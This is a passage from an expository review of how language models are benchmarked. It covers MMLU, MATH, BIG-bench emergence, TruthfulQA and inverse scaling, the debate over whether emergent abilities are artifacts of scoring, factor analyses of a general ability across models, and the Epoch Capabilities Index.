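| UnifiedQA (11 billion) | Fine-tuned on other questions | 45.6 | 56.6 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 48.9 |

The full GPT-3 beat GPT-2 in all four areas, by 17.1 points in the social sciences but only 6.5 in science and mathematics. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did little better than guessing. GPT-2 had a higher average score than they did, although the largest of them is almost nine times its size. This was because the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on thousands of multiple-choice questions, including some from MMLU.

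Hendrycks and colleagues call GPT-3's performance "lopsided". Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. GPT-3 could spell out PEMDAS, an acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, but calculated (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. The researchers suspect GPT-3 learned facts more readily than procedures, although it also did badly in professional law and on questions about everyday morality.

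"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" also reported that GPT-3 learned subjects in an unusual order, since it scored 35.0% in college mathematics but 29.9% in elementary mathematics. That difference could be due to chance, because the smallest subjects have only 100 test questions, and a score of 35% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. The gap between elementary mathematics and college medicine, where GPT-3 scored 47.4%, is less likely to be due to chance.

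As with GPT-3's unequal gains on earlier tests, the explanation may be that some subjects are harder for any model trained on web text. The table supports this explanation, since GPT-2, the full GPT-3 and UnifiedQA all did best in the social sciences, followed by "other", the humanities, and then science and mathematics. Different strengths across the three models would have been better evidence for separate skills.

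### How different preparation can reverse the order

The following year, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, published a benchmark on which GPT-2 came out ahead of GPT-3. MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them reserved for testing. A model has to write the final answer itself, and only a correct answer counts. These are the percentages it got right:

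| Model | Few-shot | Fine-tuned on MATH | Extra mathematics training, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | – | – | 6.9 |
| GPT-3 (13 billion) | 3.0 | 5.6 | – |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 5.2 | – | – |

The researchers trained GPT-2 on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises, then fine-tuned it on MATH's training problems. They gave the full GPT-3 only eight solved problems in its prompt, because OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune that version or train any version on that much text.

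In the few-shot column, the larger GPT-3 scores higher than the smaller one. Fine-tuning raises the 13-billion-parameter version's score by 2.6 points, more than the gain from a thirteenfold increase in size. GPT-2 leads the full GPT-3 because GPT-2 had the most thorough preparation and the full GPT-3 had the least. The full GPT-3 might well lead in every column if the blank cells were filled in. The extra exercises certainly helped, since a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% after training on them, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 that was 130 times larger but had not trained on them.

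Among the GPT-2 models, a fifteenfold increase in parameters added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the 33 points needed to reach 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore estimated that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters, and concluded that progress required new methods, not just larger models.

In 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50% with 540 billion parameters. Google trained the model further on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out many solutions to each problem, and took the most common answer. GPT-2's score had fallen from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out solutions, probably because early mistakes led to wrong answers. Reasoning models now rely on writing out solutions, and researchers have moved on to harder problems. *MathNet* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% of a set of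 Olympiad-level problems and GPT-5 solved 69.3%.

In an appendix to the MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report giving GPT-3 the C-Test, in which the test-taker continues a sequence such as "a, a, z, c, y, e, x". The test is a good guide to people's general ability, and their scores on it have a correlation of 0.77 with their IQ. GPT-3 did terribly until the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, but then it got about 40% of the hardest sequences right, compared with about 20% for the average person. This score was a poor guide to what else GPT-3 could do. It solved only 5.2% of the MATH problems, while a university student who disliked mathematics solved 8 out of a sample of 20.

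### More than 200 tasks

BIG-bench, released in 2022, is a collection of over 200 tasks that researchers around the world contributed. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted 210 of the tasks by how scores changed as models grew. They used results from GPT-3 and two families of Google models, LaMDA and PaLM. Their lists give these totals:

| Pattern | Tasks | Examples |
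|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 58 | Simple arithmetic, unit conversion, general knowledge |
| Near chance, then a sudden rise | 67 | Modified arithmetic, identifying irony, English proverbs |
| Never better than chance | 45 | Multistep arithmetic, sudoku, finding checkmate in one move |
| Other | 40 | Recommending films, spotting dark humour |

The last group includes tasks with too few questions, tasks on which scores depended little on model size, and five tasks on which larger models did worse. Of the 67 sudden rises, 25 appeared with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. Two of the researchers sorted the tasks by eye, so other people might sort them differently.

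Each of the first three groups contains different arithmetic tasks, so arithmetic looks less like one skill that a model either has or lacks. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in the kinds of tasks on which performance rose suddenly. They saw sudden rises especially often on tasks involving analogies and social reasoning, and less often than they had expected on mathematical tasks.

Larger models did not always do better. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the largest LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) models scored close to chance. PaLM's training text contained more computer code and more languages than LaMDA's, and PaLM split numbers into separate digits. Wei and colleagues suggest that such differences mattered, but nobody had tested this by retraining PaLM without them.

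### Tests on which larger models did worse

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 tested answered with a definition of a mirror, while the full GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best result was from the full GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could look things up online. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family.

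The scoring explains part of this, because a vague reply or "no comment" counts as truthful, and larger models gave more informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't give vague answers. Lin and colleagues think the main cause is the training, because a model that learns to predict human writing more accurately also learns to repeat the errors common in it.

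To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these matched questions. The researchers had also discarded some questions that the full GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which would make that model look worse. But scores on the original questions also fell with size in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, imitations of GPT-3 that the researchers had not used to select questions.

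TruthfulQA is thus a clear exception to the ranking claim, but not to the common-cause claim. An improvement in one ability, predicting human text, could raise scores on trivia and lower them on questions about superstitions. In a factor analysis of these models, TruthfulQA would have a negative loading.

Later models did better, though not only because they were larger. Wei and colleagues report that Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 points above chance on the multiple-choice version, while smaller Gophers did no better than guessing. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at first, but improved greatly after training on human feedback.

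*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find more tasks like this, with a top prize of $100,000. Participants had to show that larger versions of GPT-3 did worse on their task. The contest produced eleven such tasks. In one, the model had to end the sentence "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish the proverb in the usual way.

Google researchers then tried the eleven tasks on larger models, including the full PaLM. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the tasks, scores fell with model size and then rose again. Plausibly, medium-sized models can follow the misleading cue, but only the largest can also ignore it. Scores on four tasks still fell with size under the standard procedure, and even the best model often did little better than chance. GPT-4 later got every question right on one of the eleven tasks,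 which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out.

### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores stay near chance up to a certain model size and then rise well above chance. Their examples include GPT-3's three-digit arithmetic, where scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, and MMLU, on which several families of models scored near chance until they reached 70 billion or more. If many abilities emerge in this way, small models are a poor guide to what larger ones will do. That would weaken the prediction claim and make dangerous abilities harder to foresee.

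Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer to a sum right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. This is the same formula that janus had applied to tasks with many steps.

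| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 2 | 1% |
| 60% | 3 | 8% |
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 100% | 5 | 100% |

Each row adds one correct digit on average, but the first added digit raises the whole-answer score by only one percentage point, and the last raises it by 67. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a weak model can score zero by chance. With 100 questions, a model that gets 40% of digits right has a 36% chance of getting no whole answers right.

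Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 24% and the other three 26%, 25% and 25% gets no mark. If it moves to 28% for the correct option and 24% for each of the others, it gets the full mark. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in these probabilities, improves only from 0.77 to 0.69 (lower is better). If the correct option is this close to being the most probable on many questions, a small change in the probabilities can produce a big change in the test score.

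Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the corrections each answer needed, instead of marking it right or wrong, scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept right-or-wrong marking but asked many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. OpenAI offered only four model sizes at the time, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the apparently smooth curves have few points.

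Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-bench and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. A large share of BIG-bench tasks use these rules anyway, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In a better test, they took tasks where LaMDA had shown sudden jumps and rescored its answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. They also created an apparent jump in small image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

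### What the reply leaves unexplained

The formula assumes that a model's mistakes in different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, and in an addition problem a forgotten carry can make the next digit wrong. The formula also doesn't explain why p improves or guarantee that it improves smoothly. If we treat the answers to GPT-3's three-digit additions as three digits long, its scores imply that p barely rose between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, from 18% to 21%, and then reached 44% at 13 billion. The scoring rule therefore exaggerates the jump in scores but doesn't create all of it.

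Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-bench tasks, models gave steadily higher probabilities to the right answers while their test scores were still near chance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But on three tasks where a model had to write an answer, the jump remained even under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

Later work has found more cases of this kind. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese test using the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. Under both measures, performance still improved abruptly once the models' average error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, such as word length and variety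 of vocabulary, changed suddenly at the same point in training. These measures describe the model's writing rather than its success at a task, so the sudden changes are weaker evidence for emergent abilities.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, attributes some but not all reported jumps to scoring rules. According to the review, it is an open question which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

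A smooth curve can also be a poor guide to usefulness. An accountant who needs a correct total gains nothing from a model that gets four of five digits right, so the jump in whole answers is real for the accountant even if p rises steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is more encouraging for forecasters, who may be able to track p in small models and calculate when models will start getting whole answers right.

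Neither side's evidence decides between one ability and many, since either could produce sudden jumps or smooth curves.

### Joint improvement and transfer

On MMLU, GPT-3 performed at chance level with 13 billion parameters and well above chance in all four areas with 175 billion. Gopher and DeepMind's Chinchilla made similar jumps. The developers had again enlarged the whole model instead of training it in one subject, so these results show that the areas improved together, but not whether transfer between them was the cause.

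Part of the jump in all 57 MMLU subjects may also have come from learning to match an answer to a letter, which is a shared cause but much narrower than general intelligence. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 could recall many facts, scoring 57.5% on TriviaQA, yet it scored 26.0% on MMLU, where it had to reply with the letter of the right option. MMLU's questions are harder than trivia, which accounts for some of the difference. But the smallest UnifiedQA, which had only 60 million parameters but had been trained to answer questions, scored about 29.3% on MMLU.

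Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it scored 32.8% in professional law. When they trained it on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases before fine-tuning, the score rose to 36.1%. They reported only the law score, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the additional legal training also raised or lowered the model's scores in other subjects, such as philosophy or chemistry.

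## Factor analyses of many language models, from 2023

A factor analysis of GPT-3's eight sizes could have shown little except that bigger models score higher. By 2023, dozens of developers had released language models with different designs, training texts and further training, and a few large projects were running the same tests on all of them. Researchers could now study which scores rise and fall together across models, as they do with people who take a battery of tests. They found strong correlations between tests, but disagreed about how many factors are needed to describe them and whether the largest factor reflects an ability or just a model's size.

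### Three factors in 29 models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed scores from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models under the same conditions. They chose 27 tests and 29 models. The models ranged from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters and included four sizes of GPT-3 and five versions of InstructGPT. The average correlation between two tests was 0.56. A method that balances a factor model's fit against its simplicity suggested three factors.

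| Factor | Typical tests | Correlation with size (logarithm) | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Summarising news, answering questions about a passage | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Language modelling | Predicting the next token in tweets and other texts | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | Mathematics problems, finding patterns in symbols | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions. Models with this training tended to reason better but predict ordinary text worse, presumably because they had learned to give useful answers instead of imitating human text. This complicates the idea that better text prediction is what raises scores across tests. The language modelling and reasoning factors correlated at only 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.53. Better prediction may still explain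 many of the gains among models without instruction tuning, but something else can also raise reasoning scores.

Burnell and colleagues also gave each model a score on each factor. A score of zero is the average of the 29 models, and one unit is about one standard deviation.

| Model | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada (smallest) | −2.22 | −0.51 | −0.57 |
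| GPT-3 babbage | −1.38 | −0.14 | −0.57 |
| GPT-3 curie | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.44 |
| GPT-3 davinci (175 billion) | 0.69 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| InstructGPT davinci-003 (175 billion) | 1.21 | 0.47 | 3.58 |

From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, comprehension rose by 2.91 units and reasoning by only 0.55. The last InstructGPT model scored 3.60 units higher on reasoning than the largest GPT-3, although the researchers list both at the same size. OpenAI built that InstructGPT model on one trained on a lot of computer code, so instruction tuning may not account for the whole gain. Either way, further training seems to have improved reasoning more than extra size did.

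However, the reasoning factor depends heavily on two closely related models. The two newest InstructGPT models account for 78% of the sum of the 29 squared reasoning scores. All but one of the others have scores between −0.60 and 0.61. The smallest InstructGPT model, which was extremely bad at predicting text, accounts for 56% of the corresponding sum for language modelling. Without these three models, the analysis might have produced quite different factors.

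Burnell and colleagues warn that their sample is small. They estimated 351 correlations from 29 models, and their factor model fitted the scores poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and psychologists usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian method, which works better with small samples, gave much the same three factors. But it used the same 29 models, so the agreement isn't evidence that another sample would have the same structure.

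Burnell and colleagues conclude that language models' capabilities are "not monolithic", which is compatible with a strong general factor. With 27 tests and an average correlation of 0.56, an equally weighted sum captures (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance, and the first principal component must capture at least as much.

The three factors are also correlated with one another, so an analyst could put a general factor above them, as psychologists did with Thurstone's primary abilities. Comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Its loading on the general factor would therefore be

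√(0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22) = 1.00

The loadings of reasoning and language modelling would be 0.51 and 0.43. On these figures, comprehension would be practically identical to the general factor. This only redescribes the results, since one factor can often reproduce three positive correlations exactly, but it shows that finding three abilities doesn't rule out one general factor.

### From one factor to two

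Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, used a far larger sample of 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models, ran the leaderboard and tested open models that people submitted. The tests were a set of school science questions, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, TruthfulQA, and the 57 subjects of MMLU. Ilić removed the subjects on which too many models scored close to chance, which left 22 tests.

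The average correlation between tests was 0.84, and a single factor explained 85% of the variance. The second figure adds almost nothing to the first, because if 22 tests all correlated at 0.84, their first component would explain (1 + 21 × 0.84)/22, or 85%, of the variance. Ilić also found a factor that explained 85% of the variance in the scores of 88 models on the ten tests of GLUE, an older set of language tests.

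To check that the factor was stable, Ilić drew two separate batteries of ten leaderboard tests at random and extracted a general factor from each. Over 100 repetitions, the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. Johnson and colleagues had found the same in people, but in both cases Thomson's overlapping elements would also produce the correlation. The result for language models is less impressive than the human one, because nearly all the tests in both batteries were MMLU subjects with the same format and authors.

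One standard check suggested a second factor, but it consisted mostly of TruthfulQA, and Ilić left it out. Larger versions of GPT-3 had done worse on TruthfulQA, but in this broader population of models the test had a positive loading. That loading, 0.57, was the lowest of any test.

Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac published a revised study in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024. They started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing those too similar to others. They used 12 tests, some of which combined several subjects. Based on theories of human ability, they expected four group factors: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. They found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance and only one group factor, which combined reading and writing with subject knowledge.

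Part of the fall from 85% to 66% came from lower correlations between the tests. The average correlation was now 0.73, and a single factor that produced all the correlations at that level would have explained 73% of the variance. The rest of the fall, from 73% to 66%, reflects the knowledge and reading factor, which accounts for some of what the knowledge and reading tests have in common.

The general factor was still stronger than in people, whose test scores typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac. This is partly because language models don't get tired and can answer hundreds of questions, so their scores contain less random error. The models' tests had a median reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no random error. Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is realistic for the parts of a human IQ test. When two tests are equally reliable, Spearman's correction divides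 their correlation by the reliability. This raises the correlation to about 0.6 for people and 0.75 for language models, so measurement error explains a little under half of the difference.

The two versions of the study also show how much a test's loading depends on which models are tested. College mathematics had the second-lowest loading of any test in 2023, at 0.74, but a combined mathematics test had the highest in 2024. The average score in college mathematics in 2023 was only 30.9%, and guessing gives 25%, so many of the differences between models were probably luck. A test that is too hard for most of the models can have a low loading even if it requires the same ability as the other tests.

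### Intelligence or achievement?

The title of the 2024 paper raises the question of whether the results indicate "artificial general intelligence or achievement". Achievement is what someone has learned, while an intelligence test is supposed to measure how well they deal with unfamiliar problems. A pupil who has worked through ten years of past exam papers may get an excellent mark in this year's exam and still get stuck on a new kind of problem. A language model is in a similar position, because its training text contains far more schoolwork than any pupil could read.

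Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence" for two reasons. Earlier in 2024, Gignac and a colleague had argued that novelty is essential to an intelligence test, and that there may therefore be stronger evidence for artificial achievement than for artificial intelligence. The leaderboard also had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, all of which matter in human test batteries.

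Correlations alone can't settle the question, since measures of achievement also correlate with one another. Spearman's own table consisted mostly of examination ranks in school subjects. A test that a model's developers could not have prepared it for would help. Ilić and Gignac mention one that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Detterman wanted experts to write a new set of IQ tests for computers. In the first round, programmers could add whatever data and methods the tests required. In the second, the computer would have to use only the data and methods it already had, and only success in this round would count as intelligence.

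Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models partly meet the second standard, because researchers know they shouldn't train models on the benchmarks used to evaluate them. That seems generous, since a developer can follow this rule and still train a model on thousands of very similar questions.

### Puzzles from neuropsychology

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) repeated the factor analysis with newer data from 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The researchers concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and that different tests would be needed to find out what else models can and can't do. One way to reduce the role of learned knowledge is to use puzzles that require very little of it.

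The researchers adapted three tests that psychologists have long used with people. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, test-takers complete a three-by-three grid of patterns. In a test of spatial working memory, they search boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid opening boxes they already know to be empty. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, they must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Each test came in text and picture versions, and ten models took them.

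A model's average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 standard benchmarks. That is evidence that the general factor covers more than school knowledge. With only ten models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97.

The separate tests were less consistent with a single scale. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the average on standard benchmarks. They correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, but only six models had scores on both. These are the percentages that four of the ten models scored:

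| Model | Matrices, text | Matrices, pictures | Finding tokens, pictures (hard) | Card sorting, text (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 28 | 63 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59 | 40 | 79 | 78 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69 | 9 | 1 | 75 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49 | 49 | 14 | 23 |

Both versions of the matrices offered eight answers, so guessing would score about 13%. People average 81% on the picture version. Grok 4 Fast scored highest of the ten models on the text version but worse than guessing on the picture version. The researchers turned off its reasoning mode for both versions because it otherwise used up its output limit. Qwen3-VL-235B scored highest on the picture version but was one of the worst at sorting cards.

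So the ranking claim fails once pictures are included, at least for these models from 2025. This is weaker evidence against a common cause, because a model that misreads a picture may fail even if it could have worked out the pattern, just as a short-sighted person might fail a reasoning test printed in small type.

Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which settings people and models found difficult. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro struggled with much the same settings as people. For the other eight models, the correlation with human difficulty was close to zero or negative, so a test of human working memory may not measure working memory in a language model.

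### Predicting scores across families of models

In 2024, the computer scientists Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used similar statistical methods for forecasting. According to Ryan Kearns's 2025 Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they reduced 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks to three principal components. The first explained about 80% of the variance, and the three together 96.7%.

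Their aim was to solve a practical problem. Forecasters usually study how scores rise with computation within one family of models, such as the eight sizes of GPT-3, but few families have enough members to give a reliable curve. Combining families is difficult because one developer may get better results than another from the same amount of computation. Ruan and colleagues therefore split the forecast into two steps. The first gives each family its own line:

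s = t × log(c) + v

Here c is the computation used to train a model and s is its capability, which the researchers estimate from the principal components. The values of t and v belong to the family, and describe how efficiently its developer turns computation into capability. The second step uses a single S-shaped curve for each test, which applies to all the families:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(βs + α))

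The values of β and α belong to the test. With three capabilities, βs becomes a weighted sum of all three.

For example, suppose a test has β = 2 and α = −6. Models with capabilities of 2, 3 and 4 then score 12%, 50% and 88%, respectively. If one family reaches a capability of 3 with 10²² operations and another needs 10²³, the second family needs ten times as much computation for the same score. But both families lie on the same curve from capability to score, so researchers can use models from both to estimate it.

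Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to weaker models and used them to predict stronger models' performance on complex tasks, including some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The predictions were more accurate than those based on computation or parameter count alone. This supports a modified version of the prediction claim, in which predicting a model's scores takes up to three numbers instead of one, and the scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The predictions provide little evidence about a common cause, because principal components are only weighted sums of the scores.

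### Does size alone create the general factor?

Kearns suspects that all these researchers mistook size for an ability. Larger models do better at most things, so a factor found without accounting for size may simply be size. To test this, he analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the harder tasks in BIG-bench. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64.

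He then estimated the score each model should get on each task given its size, and subtracted this from its real score. This adjustment was impossible for GPT-3, which had only one model of each size. The remainders had an average correlation of 0.48, whereas they would be uncorrelated if size alone produced the original correlations. So a model that does unusually well for its size on one task tends to do so on others. The largest component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49% (from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a total of 19).

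Ilić and Gignac's results agree with this. In their sample, parameter count explained only about a quarter of the variance in the general factor. General ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Their knowledge and reading factor had almost no linear relationship with size (r = 0.11).

Kearns nevertheless calls the general factor illusory, based on an alternative he calls the structured capabilities model. It assumes that a language model's size affects several abilities, that these abilities affect its scores, and that each task has its own error. He also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped relationship between ability and score. In an ordinary factor analysis of the original scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

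But Kearns also analysed the transformed scores without information about size, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So transforming the scores split up the general factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. The split is itself hard to interpret, because other sets of factors would fit the same scores equally well.

He also tested how well each approach could predict a task that he had left out. For each of the 19 tasks, he fitted the relationship using the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the highest 20%:

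| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.47 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 |

The difference between the first two methods is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single task. Parameter count had the largest error on all 19 tasks. Scores on other tests therefore contain useful information about a model that its size does not, which is hard to reconcile with Kearns's view that the general factor is only a proxy for size.

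The evidence counts against parameter count as the sole cause of the general factor, but the factor might still reflect overall investment in training. Chinchilla, for example, beat the larger GPT-3 after training on more text. The amount of text, its quality and any further training could all raise many scores together without adding a general ability, as the imaginary developer's purchases did for models P to S. Ilić and Gignac had hoped to study some of these influences but couldn't get the information for enough models.

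### Are copied models separate test-takers?

Many models on the leaderboard are small variations on existing models. A developer downloads a model such as Meta's Llama, fine-tunes it for a few hours and submits the result under a new name. Counting each variation as a separate test-taker overstates how many distinct models were tested.

Copies can raise or lower the correlation between two skills, depending on which models developers copy. Suppose there are four original models: one is good at both reading and arithmetic, one is bad at both, one is good only at reading, and one is good only at arithmetic. The correlation between the skills is zero. If developers add seven copies of the model that is good at both, the correlation among the 11 models is 0.39. If they instead add seven copies of the model that is good only at reading, it is −0.39. Developers probably prefer to copy all-round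 models, so copies are more likely to exaggerate the general factor on a real leaderboard.

The best reply to the objection about copies is Ilić and Gignac's stricter sample. After they removed 85% of the models, the average correlation was still 0.73. It was 0.84 in the 2023 study, but the tests were different too, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the copies. Kearns kept almost every model on the leaderboard, so his sample of 4,395 is less informative than its size suggests.

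Removing near-copies also doesn't make the remaining models independent. Most developers use similar designs and train on much of the same web text, so their models may have similar strengths for that reason alone. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes quickly. A factor analysis of models from 2023 may be a poor guide to models trained in a different way.

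### Leaked questions

Test questions and answers often end up on the web, and from there in training text. Such leaks can make scores on tests of unrelated skills correlate. For example, scores on two tests might vary independently across models, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. If half the models then train on the questions for both tests and gain 20 points on each, the leak adds as much variance to each score as the skill does. Because the same models gain on both tests, the scores now correlate at 0.5. If only one test had leaked, the scores would still be uncorrelated, and if the skills were correlated, the leak would make that correlation look weaker.

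The factor analyses don't measure this effect. Kearns discusses it as a threat to benchmarks but doesn't estimate its size, and Ilić and Gignac rely on researchers' awareness of the problem. Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests in 2024, partly because some models showed signs of training on the benchmark questions or very similar data.

Training on text similar to a test's can also affect a factor, even if no questions leaked. Among the 29 models Burnell and colleagues studied, GPT-NeoX had the highest language modelling score and GPT-J the second highest. EleutherAI had trained both on The Pile, a collection of text, and predicting text from The Pile was one of the four main tests of that factor. GPT-J has only 6 billion parameters, but it scored 1.11, compared with 0.13 for the largest GPT-3. Some of its lead may come from having trained on similar text.

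The neuropsychological tests partly address the concern about leaked answers. Haznitrama and colleagues generated the text matrices with a program, so a model could not have memorised the answers, and the card and token tests require a model to respond to feedback. The correlation of 0.86 with standard benchmarks suggests that leaked answers are not the main source of the general factor. But all three tests are famous, and their rules and best strategies are on the web.

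### Tests with overlapping content

Scores on two tests are likely to correlate if the tests require nearly the same skills. In Kearns's data, the highest correlation, 0.93, was between two tasks that both require looking up the properties of objects in a short description. The lowest, 0.11, was between judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and working out who is telling the truth in a chain of claims.

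Across the four studies that report an average correlation, it falls as the tests become more varied:

| Study | Tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić (2023) | 22, nearly all MMLU subjects | 0.84 |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 12, grouped into broader areas | 0.73 |
| Kearns (2025) | 19 multiple-choice tasks, including logic, sarcasm and counting | 0.64 |
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 27, including summaries, mathematics and text prediction | 0.56 |

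The models differed too, so variety may not explain the whole pattern. In Ilić's first study, skill at matching an answer to the right letter could also have contributed to every MMLU score.

Ilić and Gignac reply that overlap can't be the full explanation. The verbal parts of the Wechsler IQ tests also overlap a lot, yet people's scores on them correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, well below 0.73. Among the researchers' six shortest tests, which have more random error, the average correlation was 0.63, still slightly above the human range. These comparisons make it unlikely that similar content alone produced the general factor. They don't show how far the factor extends beyond verbal tests, because the leaderboard had no other kind. Haznitrama and colleagues' results on picture puzzles suggest that a wider battery would have a weaker general factor, but ten models are too few to estimate how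 much weaker.

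## Single capability scores and the dimensions they miss, 2025 and 2026

While researchers were still debating how many factors explain language models' scores, two organisations began publishing a single number for each model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates how long a task each model can complete. The two numbers agree fairly well, and Epoch's number predicts many benchmark scores. But models with similar overall scores often rank differently from one test to the next, and it is still unclear why a single dimension fits the scores as well as it does.

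### How the Epoch index links models that share no test

A benchmark can only separate models within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, points out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. On an easy benchmark, two recent models might both score nearly 100%. No single test can therefore compare GPT-2, GPT-3 and the models of 2026.

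The index avoids this problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is as well as how capable each model is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

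For example, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML, it is 0.37, which gives 59%. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML.

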